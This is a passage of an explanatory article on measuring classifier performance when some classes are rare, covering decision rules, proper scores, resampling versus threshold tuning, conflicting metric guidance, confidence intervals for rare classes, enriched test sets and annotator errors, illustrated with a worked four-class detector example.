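If nobody can agree on costs, developers sometimes choose a rule that compares each class's probability with its prevalence. One such rule divides each probability by the prevalence of its class and chooses the class with the largest result. This maximises balanced accuracy, which is the average sensitivity across classes. Labelling cases with input x as class k adds an amount proportional to fₖ(x), the likelihood of x under class k, so the best label is the class with the highest likelihood. By Bayes' theorem, fₖ(x) is proportional to P(k | x)/πₖ, where πₖ is the prevalence of class k, so this is the same class the rule chooses.

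This rule has costs built in, because it treats an error on class k as costing 1/πₖ.

Carpita and Golia compare this ratio rule with the standard rule, which chooses the highest probability, and with a difference rule, which subtracts the prevalence from each probability and chooses the largest result. With two classes, the ratio and difference rules are identical, because both flag a case when its probability of being an event exceeds the prevalence of events. With more classes they can disagree, as in this invented case from the four-class detector:

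| Class | Probability | Minus prevalence | Divided by prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 80% | −15 points | 0.84 |
| A | 11% | +8 points | 3.7 |
| B | 5% | +3.5 points | 3.3 |
| C | 4% | +3.5 points | 8.0 |

The standard rule labels the case benign, the difference rule labels it A, and the ratio rule labels it C, even though it has only a 4% chance of being C.

The difference rule also maximises accuracy minus chance accuracy, which is the numerator of Cohen's kappa. This is because each use of label k adds P(k | x) to the expected number of correct labels and πₖ to the number expected by chance, and the rule chooses the label with the largest P(k | x) − πₖ.

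The earlier example with one measurement and three classes shows how far apart the rules can be. The majority class makes up 95% of cases there, type A 4% and type B 1%. The last column charges 20 for a missed event and 1 for a false alarm:

| Rule | Sensitivity, type A | Sensitivity, type B | False alarms per 10,000 cases | Cost per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 28% | 10% | 51 | 7,600 |
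| Lowest expected cost | 82% | 59% | 1,680 | 3,940 |
| Difference | 83% | 68% | 1,970 | 4,000 |
| Ratio | 84% | 84% | 3,014 | 4,600 |

The difference rule has almost as low a cost as the best rule here, but only because the cost of a miss, 20, is close to the ratio of majority cases to type A cases. If the cost of a miss were 3, both prevalence rules would produce far too many false alarms.

### The rules on simulated and real data

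Carpita and Golia first tested the three rules on simulated data. They drew 5,000 random sets of class probabilities, one for each case, and then drew each case's true class from its set, so the probabilities were correct by construction. They applied the rules to these cases and repeated the whole process 1,000 times for each setting. The settings had three, four or five classes, and the largest class was between 1.5 and 13.5 times as common as the smallest.

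The standard rule always had the highest accuracy, as the theory requires. The other two had higher balanced accuracy and macro F1 throughout. Of these, the difference rule generally had higher accuracy and macro F1, while the ratio rule tended to have higher balanced accuracy as the imbalance grew. When all classes were equally common, the three rules performed alike.

They then used four real data sets. The football data cover 3,014 matches in Italy's top league, with probabilities calculated from the odds of ten betting companies. The two wine data sets contain quality grades that tasters gave to 1,599 red and 4,898 white Portuguese wines. The heart data contain disease grades for 297 patients on a five-step scale. The probabilities for the wines and the patients came from a simple regression model for ordered classes.

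| Data set | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, difference | Accuracy, ratio | Macro F1, standard | Macro F1, difference | Macro F1, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 53.5% | 48.4% | 48.1% | 0.399 | 0.460 | 0.462 |
| Red wine | 59.2% | 57.4% | 42.0% | 0.417 | 0.442 | 0.387 |
| White wine | 51.8% | 48.7% | 34.9% | 0.298 | 0.323 | 0.296 |
| Heart disease | 62.6% | 59.8% | 56.0% | 0.380 | 0.410 | 0.396 |

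The ratio rule had the highest balanced accuracy on all four, as the derivation predicts. The gains and their price are clearer for individual classes:

| Class | Sensitivity, standard | Sensitivity, difference | Sensitivity, ratio | Precision, standard | Precision, difference | Precision, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football: draws | 1.9% | 28.2% | 30.9% | 53.6% | 31.2% | 31.1% |
| Red wine: lowest grade | 0% | 4.8% | 44.4% | 0% | 25.0% | 8.3% |
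| White wine: lowest grade | 3.3% | 7.1% | 47.0% | 54.5% | 31.7% | 11.6% |
| White wine: highest grade | 0% | 0.6% | 44.4% | 0% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Heart disease: most severe grade | 13.8% | 20.0% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 36.1% | 19.7% |

Draws are fairly common, at 26% of matches, but they are hard to predict, so they are seldom the most likely result. The standard rule found about 15 of 784 draws. The alternatives found 15 to 16 times as many, but their accuracy was about five points lower. Only 31% of the matches they predicted as draws were draws, not much better than the 26% expected from random guessing. They also identified only about half of the home wins, compared with 85% under the standard rule.

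The ratio rule's drawbacks were much greater on the wines. It found nearly half of the worst red wines, but about eleven out of twelve wines that it put in that grade did not belong there. On both kinds of wine, it was less accurate than always predicting the most common grade. The difference rule had a milder effect and the highest macro F1 on three of the four data sets, but it still missed at least 93% of the wines in every rare grade.

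With better probabilities, the ratio rule sacrificed less accuracy. Carpita and Golia repeated the white-wine test with XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. The ratio rule's accuracy rose from 34.9% to 47.4%, within about three points of the standard rule's, and its macro F1 became the highest of the three rules.

Carpita and Golia conclude that both alternatives are preferable to the standard rule when classes are imbalanced. That is true for someone who values all classes equally, but a user who pays for every false alarm might disagree. They also left out class ratios of 100 to 1 or more, which they describe as typical of fraud detection.

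### The case for reporting probabilities instead of labels

The statistician Frank Harrell argues in *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* that a model should output probabilities rather than class labels, and that developers should judge it by how good those probabilities are. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues similarly write that imbalance "is not a problem in itself". They attribute the trouble to measuring accuracy at a fixed threshold, and think users should choose a threshold that reflects their own costs.

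Two scores are standard for this purpose. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for an event and 0 otherwise. Log loss is cross-entropy, the usual training loss, averaged over the cases. Both are proper scores, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. Accuracy does not reward this, as a case with a true event probability of 30% shows:

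| Probability the model gives | Expected accuracy at a 50% threshold | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.300 | Infinite |
| 30% | 70% | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 49% | 70% | 0.246 | 0.685 |

Harrell shows that accuracy can favour the wrong model. In a simulation of 400 people, age and sex both had strong effects on the outcome, but the model that ignored sex had the highest accuracy. Harrell extends the criticism to sensitivity and the false positive rate, which, like accuracy, jump when a probability barely crosses the threshold.

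This argument explains much of what goes wrong with Detector 1. If a model's probabilities are right, a hospital and a fraud team can use it with different thresholds without retraining it. But the argument depends on good calibration, meaning that events occur in, for example, about 30% of the cases given a probability of 30%. This is hard to achieve for rare classes. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, simulated data with 50%, 20% and 2% events. At 2%, all the models were miscalibrated, and even those trained on unaltered data varied widely from one simulated sample to the next.

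A cost-based threshold can fail when a model's probabilities are inaccurate. If a model gives 3% to cases whose true risk is 10%, a threshold of 4.8% will miss them all. If the model still ranks cases well, developers can instead try many thresholds on validation data and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Elkan recommends this method for naive Bayes classifiers, which usually rank cases well but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

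Changing the threshold doesn't help if the model gives every case the same probability, because any threshold then flags all of the cases or none. Elkan notes that this often happens with the decision-tree program C4.5 when all classes but one are rare, because it prunes its tree to a single node. A milder version of the problem occurs when a model is too simple to represent the true probabilities. According to *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, the best version of such a model depends on the costs, so training with weights that reflect the costs can do better than moving the threshold afterwards.

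Some systems also have to act without human review. A payment system must approve or refuse a card within moments, so its developers have to set the threshold in advance and then check how many frauds it approves and how many legitimate payments it refuses. They can measure these errors with sensitivity and precision, but not with a Brier score, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

Overall probability scores share a weakness with accuracy because they are also averages over all cases. In the simulations with 2% events, a model that gave everyone a risk of zero would have had a Brier score of 0.02. Carriero and colleagues' best models also scored 0.02, although they distinguished events from non-events reasonably well. Log loss would heavily penalize a model that gave every event a probability of zero, but not one that gave every case a probability equal to the prevalence. In the four-class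 example, predicting the class prevalences for every case removed most of the loss.

### How resampling and reweighting shift probabilities

Many developers leave the threshold at 50% and change how they train the model. They delete majority cases (undersampling), repeat minority cases (oversampling), or reweight the loss. SMOTE, a popular method from 2002, creates artificial minority cases at random points between a real minority case and one of its nearest minority neighbours.

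All of these methods teach the model that events are more common than they are. If events make up a fraction π of real cases and a fraction b of the altered training data, and nothing else changes, then

odds from the model = true odds × [b/(1 − b)] / [π/(1 − π)],

where the odds are p/(1 − p). Balancing the classes makes b equal to 0.5, so with 1% events the odds come out 99 times too high. A case with a true risk of 1% gets a probability of 50%, and one with a true risk of 8.3% gets 90%. Flagging cases above 50% after balancing is therefore the same as flagging cases above the prevalence without balancing. In the four-class test set, where 5% of cases are events, balancing events against benign cases is the right choice if a miss costs 19 false alarms.

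Elkan extends this to other costs by multiplying the number of non-events by t/(1 − t), which makes a 50% threshold act like a threshold of t. For a miss cost of 20, that means keeping one benign case in 20. But Elkan argues that changing the class balance has little effect on standard Bayesian classifiers or on how decision trees grow, and recommends training on the original data and applying the costs afterwards.

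The results of van den Goorbergh and colleagues closely match the formula. They measured the calibration intercept, the constant that would have to be added to a model's log-odds to make them right on average. A negative value means that the model overestimates risk. For balanced training data, the formula predicts an intercept of −ln[(1 − π)/π]:

| Data | Share of events | Predicted intercept | Measured intercept after balancing |
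|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| Ovarian tumours | 19% | −1.44 | −1.32 to −1.50 |
| Simulation | 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| Simulation | 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

Such errors matter to anyone who acts on the probabilities. One measure of a model's usefulness weighs the cancers found against unnecessary treatment. By that measure, using a balanced model on the tumour data to refer every patient whose predicted probability of cancer was above a threshold of 30% or more would have done more harm than referring nobody.

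Developers correct the probabilities by reversing the formula. With several classes, they multiply each probability by its class's real prevalence, divide it by that class's share of the training data, and rescale the results to add up to one. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of the four classes gives a case a 10% probability of being benign and a 30% probability of being each type of event. The corrected probabilities are 86% for benign, 8% for type A, 4% for type B and 1% for type C.

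This correction works only if the altered training data changed nothing but the class shares. SMOTE breaks that condition because its artificial cases do not follow the same distribution as real ones. Small samples break it too, because a model can overfit the few minority cases it sees repeatedly. Adding a constant to the log-odds, as Van den Goorbergh and colleagues did, corrects the average error but not probabilities that are too extreme, which were common after SMOTE. Carriero and colleagues also found that recalibration did not always undo the miscalibration. Reweighting may barely change a large network's final scores, in which case the formula would correct for a shift that never happened.

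### Resampling compared with moving the threshold

If resampling mainly moves the threshold, it should improve the scores that depend on a threshold and leave the ranking of cases alone. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues tested this on 106 two-class data sets with six kinds of model in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026). The table gives the share of the 636 combinations in which SMOTE did better than no resampling:

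| Score | SMOTE better |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the sensitivities | 83.5% |
| F1 | 61.8% |
| ROC area | 49.7% |
| Precision-recall area | 34.3% |

SMOTE also worsened the Brier score in 470 of the combinations. With random forests and gradient boosting (the family that includes XGBoost), a tuned threshold without resampling beat SMOTE by a median of about 0.04 on the geometric mean and had a better Brier score. Intharah and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise the geometric mean on training data, which gave threshold tuning an advantage on that measure. Weighting the classes gave about the same results as SMOTE.

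Clinical data show the same pattern. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) retrained models for ten medical problems, covering 605,842 patients, with each of three methods for balancing the classes. The ROC area fell slightly on average with each method, by 0.002 to 0.01, and the Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080.

One study appears to favour resampling. Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, compared methods on 45 two-class tasks. Tuning the threshold raised F1 by 0.059 on average over an untuned threshold of 50%, while SMOTE combined with tuning raised it by 0.076. The averages for each type of model explain the difference:

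| Model | Gain in F1, tuned threshold | Gain in F1, SMOTE and tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Random forest | 0.101 | 0.092 |
| Small neural network | 0.035 | 0.170 |

Tuning alone did better than SMOTE for three of the four types of model. The neural network may have gained more from SMOTE because it stopped training early, when balancing should matter most if rare classes take longer to learn. Musayev did not test that explanation. Two-thirds of the tasks were synthetic, and the real ones came from only three sources.

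Musayev also found that the benefit of tuning varied with imbalance. It was slightly negative below 5 to 1, peaked at 0.120 between 15 to 1 and 40 to 1, and fell to 0.045 above 100 to 1, perhaps because the validation data then held too few events to choose a threshold reliably. On a well-known card-payment dataset with 577 legitimate payments for every fraud, tuning did not benefit a random forest. Calibration error did not predict which models would benefit, so Musayev recommends always trying tuning.

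For some models, resampling can do more than move the threshold. In simulations by Carriero and colleagues where 2% of cases were events, it improved how well random forests and support vector machines ranked cases, but often worsened their calibration. Intharah and colleagues describe a 2019 benchmark by Kovács in which SMOTE raised the average area under the ROC curve for decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881. That benchmark did not include strong combinations of trees or tuned thresholds, and later studies found that the gains largely disappear with stronger models.

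Most of this evidence comes from two-class problems. Intharah and colleagues examined 37 methods in the SMOTE family, 24 of which researchers had run only on two classes. Resampling may work better with more classes. *Tabular Imbalanced Learning* (2026) reports that SMOTE had the highest F1 on multiclass tasks in its benchmark, although an unmodified XGBoost was close behind. Moving the threshold is harder with more classes, because a four-class detector needs a weight for each class instead of a single cut-off, and developers have to choose those weights using whatever rare cases their validation data contain.

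## Choosing metrics and testing on enough rare cases

No metric suits every detector, because the right choice depends on what people do with the labels. A team can make the choice in six steps:

1. Name the action that each label triggers.
2. Rank the errors by the harm they do.
3. Estimate how common each class will be in actual use.
4. Set a minimum sensitivity for each critical class and a limit on the number of alarms.
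5. Among the models that meet both requirements, choose the one with the lowest expected cost.
6. Publish the full confusion matrix, with the results of the always-majority baseline beside it.

The team should fix the numbers in step 4 before testing, so that nobody can pick limits that favour a particular model.

*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, also starts with the question of what decision an AI tool changes. A later question is who bears the consequences of its false positives and false negatives. In practice, the US health system UW Health considers a model's alarm rate and ratio of work-ups to detections, as well as its sensitivity and precision, according to *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*.

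### Applying the steps to the two detectors

Suppose that in the four-class example, staff review cases labelled A within a day and those labelled B within an hour, and respond to those labelled C at once. The worst error is to label a type C event benign, because nobody will look at it. Labelling it A does less harm, since someone will see it within a day. Detector 1 labels all 50 type C events benign, while Detector 2 labels 8 of them benign and another 7 as A or B.

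To estimate prevalence, experts label a random sample of recent cases. Suppose they find the same class shares as in the test set. The team requires a sensitivity of at least 60% for each type of event, and its reviewers can check up to 1,200 alarms per 10,000 cases:

| | Always benign | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5.00% | 4.80% | 7.15% |
| Sensitivity for A, B and C | 0%, 0%, 0% | 10%, 0%, 0% | 80%, 73%, 70% |
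| Alarms per 10,000 cases | 0 | 40 | 1,022 |
| At least 60% of each type | No | No | Yes |
| At most 1,200 alarms | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only Detector 2 qualifies, although it has the highest error rate.

### With room for only 100 alarms

If reviewers can check only 100 alarms per 10,000 cases, no detector can meet the same minimums, because finding 60% of the 500 events takes at least 300 alarms even if every alarm is real. Of the two detectors, only Detector 1 stays within the new limit, so a team that must check every alarm cannot use Detector 2. Detector 1 finds 30 events and none of type B or C.

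A team that may leave some alarms unchecked has better options. The table gives the average results:

| How the team uses its 100 checks | Events found | Type C events found |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 alarms from Detector 1 | 30 | 0 |
| 100 random alarms from Detector 2 | 41 | 4 |
| All 40 from Detector 1, then 60 random ones from Detector 2 | 54 | 2 or 3 |
| 100 random C labels from Detector 2 | 31 | 24 |

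The third option finds the most events because 75% of Detector 1's alarms are real. Its total is 54 or 55, however much the two sets of alarms overlap. The fourth finds far more type C events, and is the better choice if finding one is worth more than about twice as much as finding an event of another type. It still falls short of the 60% minimum for type C. Reaching that minimum, 30 of the 50 events, would take about 124 checks of C labels.

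If Detector 2 also gives probabilities, the team can check the most probable events first instead of choosing at random. The team should then compare models by how many events of each type each model ranks in its top 100 cases.

### Where published guidance conflicts

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) presents a framework for choosing image analysis metrics, which 73 experts developed through workshops and repeated surveys. Users answer questions about their problem, such as whether confusing some classes is worse than confusing others and whether the class proportions in the test set match those in the target population. They then follow a decision tree, based on their answers, to a set of metrics.

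Maier-Hein and colleagues generally recommend expected cost when some confusions are worse than others. Otherwise, they suggest accuracy, balanced accuracy or the Matthews correlation, depending on how common each class is. These scores can hide poor performance on a single class, so they also recommend measuring each class separately, by default with the area under the ROC curve. They recommend reporting confidence intervals for every metric.

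In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) judged 32 measures for models that estimate the probability of one event. Their criteria were that a measure should be proper, as the Brier score is, and that it should either assess only statistical performance or fully account for how serious each kind of error is. F1 was the only measure that failed both.

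*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025) recommends reporting the ROC area, a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted probabilities for events and non-events, and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit. An earlier version of this journal article made the same recommendations.

Net benefit is the number of true alarms minus the number of false alarms, with each false alarm weighted by its harm relative to a miss. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, Detector 2's 600 false alarms count as 30. Subtracting these from the 422 events it flags leaves a net benefit of 392 per 10,000 cases. Detector 1's net benefit is 29.5, compared with 25 for flagging every case and 0 for flagging none.

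Van Calster and colleagues use ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to show how other scores can mislead. Of the 894 women in the data, 434 had a malignant tumour, 23% more than the model predicted. Correcting the probabilities improved every score that rewards correct probabilities. But at the recommended threshold of 10%, accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation all became markedly worse. The corrected model found more of the malignant tumours but raised more false alarms. A 10% threshold means accepting up to nine false alarms for each malignant tumour found, which accuracy does not take into account.

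Van Calster and colleagues also reject minimum sensitivities like the ones in step 4. They argue that a rule such as "at least 90%" has no basis in decision theory, because the threshold it leads to depends on prevalence and on how well the model separates the classes. For example, with the two normal distributions whose means are two standard deviations apart, a sensitivity of 90% requires the same cut-off at any prevalence. That cut-off is best when a miss is as bad as about 33 false alarms if events make up 5% of cases, but about 700 if they make up 0.25%.

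A minimum sensitivity therefore implies a cost for each missed event. A minimum can still be useful if a contract or regulation requires one, or if nobody is willing to estimate that cost directly. But the team should calculate the implied cost and check whether it is reasonable.

Guidance conflicts most over F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a reporting guideline for orthopaedics, calls F1 and the Matthews correlation "particularly important for imbalanced datasets". Ghanem, Ghaith and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations in Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Imbalanced Binary Outcome Classification*, recommend both of these and the precision-recall area, and warn against relying on the ROC area:

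| Guidance | F1 | ROC area | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maier-Hein and colleagues | An option for individual classes | Default | Sometimes preferable |
| Van Calster and colleagues | Advise against | Essential | Advise against |
| Ghanem and colleagues | Recommended | Not enough alone | Recommended |
| *STORM‐AI* | Particularly important | Listed as common | Not listed |

Ghanem and colleagues are right that a model can have a high area under the ROC curve and still miss nearly every event at the threshold in use, but wrong that class imbalance affects the true and false positive rates that the curve plots. Five researchers, including Van Calster, co-wrote both *Metrics Reloaded* and the stricter guidance, so the disagreement is not between separate professional groups.

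Some recent evaluations of AI systems, including *PreAct-Bench* and the misuse-monitoring benchmark of Pramod and colleagues, also use fixed limits. These limits are easy to understand, but, like minimum sensitivities, they are not based on a stated judgment of how bad each kind of error is.

Publishing the full confusion matrix partly resolves the dispute over which metric to report, because readers can calculate F1, balanced accuracy or expected cost themselves. They still need the model's probabilities or scores to check calibration or the ROC area.

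### What published studies report

Many studies do not report enough for readers to make these calculations. *On the usage of artificial intelligence in leprosy care* (De Andrade, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies. Accuracy was the most common metric. Twenty-two studies reported it, and only one of those had equal numbers of cases in each class. Fourteen studies reported sensitivity, seven reported precision and two reported the Matthews correlation.

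Class counts in the review show that some of the accuracy figures mean little. Yasir and colleagues reported 90% accuracy for a model that distinguishes nine skin diseases, using 775 images, 24 of which showed leprosy. If the test images had the same mix, the model could have misclassified every leprosy image and still reached 90%. Beesetty and colleagues reported 73% accuracy on a collection in which 93% of the images showed leprosy. A rule that always answered "leprosy" would have scored 93% on the whole collection, although the model's test may have used a different mix.

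Ghanem and colleagues reviewed 60 papers that predict outcomes of spine surgery, such as infection or readmission to hospital. All but one reported the ROC area, but only 33 reported sensitivity and 13 showed a confusion matrix. Some of the models missed all or nearly all of the events they were meant to predict. Gowd and colleagues trained models on 42,194 neck operations, 0.58% of which led to a surgical site infection. Their infection model had a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity, the share of non-events it labelled correctly, of 100%. Their blood transfusion model had a ROC area of 0.90 but found only 2.9% of the patients who needed a transfusion.

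Some studies report even less. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Community-Based Primary Health Care* reviewed 90 studies and found that 31 gave no performance figures and 46 of the other 59 used a single measure.

These reviews cover particular areas of medicine, so they don't show how common the problem is elsewhere. But Ghanem and colleagues cite a wider survey, in which Haixiang and colleagues reviewed 517 papers on imbalanced classification. In 38% of those papers, the researchers used accuracy even though they knew their classes were imbalanced.

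### What 50 rare cases can show

The test set in the constructed example has 10,000 cases, but only the 50 type C cases can be used to measure sensitivity for type C. Detector 2 found 35 of them, and it would probably find a different number in another 50 type C cases from the same population.

A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. Statisticians design it so that, over many repeated samples, about 95% of the intervals contain the true value. For a fraction such as sensitivity, the Wilson interval is a good choice. It contains every possible true sensitivity p that satisfies

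|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √[p(1 − p)/n],

where p̂ is the observed sensitivity and n is the number of cases in the class. Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For Detector 2, the results are:

| Type | Events found | Sensitivity | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 of 300 | 80% | 75% to 84% |
| B | 110 of 150 | 73% | 66% to 80% |
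| C | 35 of 50 | 70% | 56% to 81% |

Detector 2 passed the 60% minimum for type C, but its true sensitivity could be lower. The whole interval would be above 60% only if the detector had found at least 37 of the 50.

Detector 1 found none of the 50 events, but its true sensitivity could still be above zero. A detector with a true sensitivity of 6% would miss all 50 in about one test out of 20. A detector can also get a perfect result by chance. With a true sensitivity of 95%, it would find 59 events in a row with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A team therefore needs 59 events without a miss to show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is above 95%. If the detector misses one, the team needs 93 events in total.

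Type C makes up 0.5% of cases, so a random sample needs about 11,800 cases to contain 59 of that type on average. Estimating a sensitivity of 70% to within five percentage points requires about 320 type C cases, or a random sample of about 65,000. For medical prediction models, Van Calster and colleagues cite early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 events and note that researchers now have more specific methods for calculating sample sizes.

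Some published tests have used far fewer rare cases. Ghanem and colleagues reviewed a model by Arvind and colleagues that predicted deaths after neck surgery. Of the 20,879 patients, 21 died. The model had a ROC area of 0.979, a sensitivity of 16.7% and a precision of 2.8%. That sensitivity and precision fit a test set with six deaths, in which the model flagged 36 patients, one of whom died. The 95% Wilson interval for one out of six runs from 3% to 56%, so the test shows almost nothing about the model's sensitivity.

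Small numbers also make it hard to rank detectors. Suppose a third detector finds the same 35 type C events as Detector 2 and five more. The comparison depends on those five cases, because the two detectors agree on the other 45. If the detectors were equally good, all five disagreements would favour the same detector about 6% of the time, so even a lead of ten percentage points could be due to chance.

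All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. If the 50 type C cases were images from only ten patients, they would contain less information than images from 50 patients, and the true uncertainty would be greater than calculated. Maier-Hein and colleagues say that ignoring such grouping, as when several images come from one patient, is a common flaw in applying metrics.

### Enriched test sets

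A team can deliberately add rare cases to a test set instead of collecting a huge random sample. This enriched test set gives a more precise estimate of sensitivity, but scores that depend on prevalence no longer apply to real use.

Suppose an enriched set has 500 cases of each class, and Detector 2 labels about the same fractions of each class C as before. To get back to 10,000 cases with the real class shares, the team multiplies each row by the real number of cases divided by the number in the enriched set:

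| True class | Cases in the set | Labelled C | Multiplier | Labelled C per 10,000 real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 500 | 5 | 19 | 95 |
| A | 500 | 8 | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| B | 500 | 17 | 0.3 | 5.1 |
| C | 500 | 350 | 0.1 | 35 |

In the enriched set, the classifier labels 380 cases as type C and is right about 350 of them, a precision of 92%. After weighting, 35 out of about 140 are right, a precision of 25%. The sensitivity for type C is 70% with or without weighting, and its interval has narrowed to between 66% and 74%.

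The weighted precision is much less certain, because it depends mainly on five mislabelled benign cases. The Wilson interval for 5 out of 500 is 0.4% to 2.3%, which means between 41 and 220 false C labels per 10,000 real cases. Precision could therefore be between 13% and 41%, even if all the other figures were exact. A better design keeps all 9,500 benign cases already in the test set and adds rare cases to them.

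Weighting corrects the proportion of each class but not the mix of cases within a class. If the extra type C events come from a specialist centre that sees only obvious examples, the measured sensitivity will be higher than it would be in ordinary use.

Some benchmarks have high event rates because of how researchers define the task. Hermary and colleagues explain that a common test with CIFAR-10 treats one of the ten classes as normal and the other nine as anomalies, so 90% of the test images are anomalous. In VisA, a collection of industrial inspection images, 55.5% of the test images show a defect, but only 0.61% of the pixels do. Precision therefore needs different weights for images and for pixels, and a factory can't use either rate to estimate how many of its own products are defective.

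A team can also save effort by labelling only some of the cases. It could label all 1,022 cases that Detector 2 flags and a random tenth of the 8,978 it does not flag, then give each case in that tenth a weight of ten. The tenth would contain about 8 of the 78 missed events on average, so the estimate of misses would be rough. But if the team labelled only the flagged cases, it could not measure sensitivity at all.

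### Wrong labels in a rare class

Label errors limit how well a test can measure performance. Suppose that annotators mistakenly label 1% of the 9,500 benign cases as type C. Those 95 cases would outnumber the 50 real type C events, so only 34% of the cases labelled type C would be real. Mislabelling 1% of the real type C events would affect only half a case on average.

A perfect detector would then appear to have a sensitivity of 50/145, or 34%, for type C. Detector 2 labels about 1% of benign cases as C, so it would agree with the wrong label on about one of the 95 mislabeled cases. It would appear to find 36 of 145, or 25%, although its true sensitivity is 70%. Almost no overall score would reveal the problem, because the mistakes affect less than 1% of the test set.

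Correcting these mistakes takes fairly little work, because experts can recheck all 145 cases labelled C instead of all 10,000. If they recheck only the cases where the detector disagrees with the label, they will correct mistakes that lower the detector's score and leave those that raise it. Finding type C events among the cases labelled benign is harder, because experts must check a random sample of those cases as well as the ones a detector flags.

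### Annotators who rarely see an event

People tend to miss a larger share of events when they are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied how this affects labels and the models trained on them. They first analysed an earlier experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as blasts, which are cancerous, or non-blasts. When 10% of the images showed blasts, the students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more.

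The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 participants on DiagnosUs, an online platform where people compete to label medical images. Blasts made up 20% of the images that needed labels. Participants received feedback only on the third of their images that had known answers. Blasts made up 20% of these feedback images for some groups and 50% for others. Some groups answered yes or no, while others gave a probability.

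When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, individuals who answered yes or no missed roughly 35% to 40% of blasts. Combining nine of their answers for each image reduced this to 28%. Image classifiers trained on the combined labels missed 24% of blasts in new images. When blasts made up 50% of the feedback, both people and the trained classifiers missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms.

Recalibration did more to reduce misses. The researchers used the images with known answers to fit the formula

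ln[q/(1 − q)] = α ln[p/(1 − p)] + β,

where p is the original probability, q is the corrected one, and α and β are constants. Correcting each person's answers separately and then averaging them left a miss rate of about 55%, because the averages were too low. Among images with an average between 29% and 43%, for example, about three-quarters were blasts. Applying the formula again to the averages reduced the miss rate to about 9%, with false alarms on only about 3% of non-blasts.

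The method needs enough events with known answers to fit the formula, and these may be hard to find for a class as rare as type C. The experiment's prevalence of 20% is also far higher than in many detection problems, so it does not show how well recalibration works when only one case in 200 is an event.

Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation*, show mathematically when majority voting works. They assume that annotators err independently given the true class. As the number of annotators grows, the majority label becomes correct for every class if, roughly, the annotators' average accuracy on each class stays above 50%. The condition applies to each class separately, so high accuracy on benign cases cannot make up for poor accuracy on events.

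With two classes, a majority vote finds fewer events than a single annotator does if each annotator misses more than half of them. If each finds 40% of events, a majority vote of three annotators finds 35% and a majority vote of seven finds 29%. Overall accuracy may still rise, because voting also removes errors on the benign cases, which are far more numerous.

The number of competent annotators a class needs for majority voting to work depends on how well the other annotators recognise it. If some annotators recognise 80% of the events in a class and the rest recognise 20%, more than half must be in the better group. If the rest recognise none, the better group must make up more than 62.5%. Shared habits, such as those the prevalence effect produces, can also make annotators' errors dependent, and extra votes then help less than the theory predicts.

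Singer and colleagues propose a method that estimates the difficulty of each case and each annotator's ability on each class. GLAD, an older method, also estimates difficulty but gives each annotator only one ability score, so it cannot represent someone who is good at recognising benign cases and poor at recognising events. Of the five methods tested on 33 real crowdsourcing data sets, the new method had the highest sensitivity for minority classes, and its balanced accuracy was competitive.

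When there are more than two classes, the new method assumes that an annotator's wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes. This assumption may not hold for rare events, which annotators may mistake mainly for the majority class.
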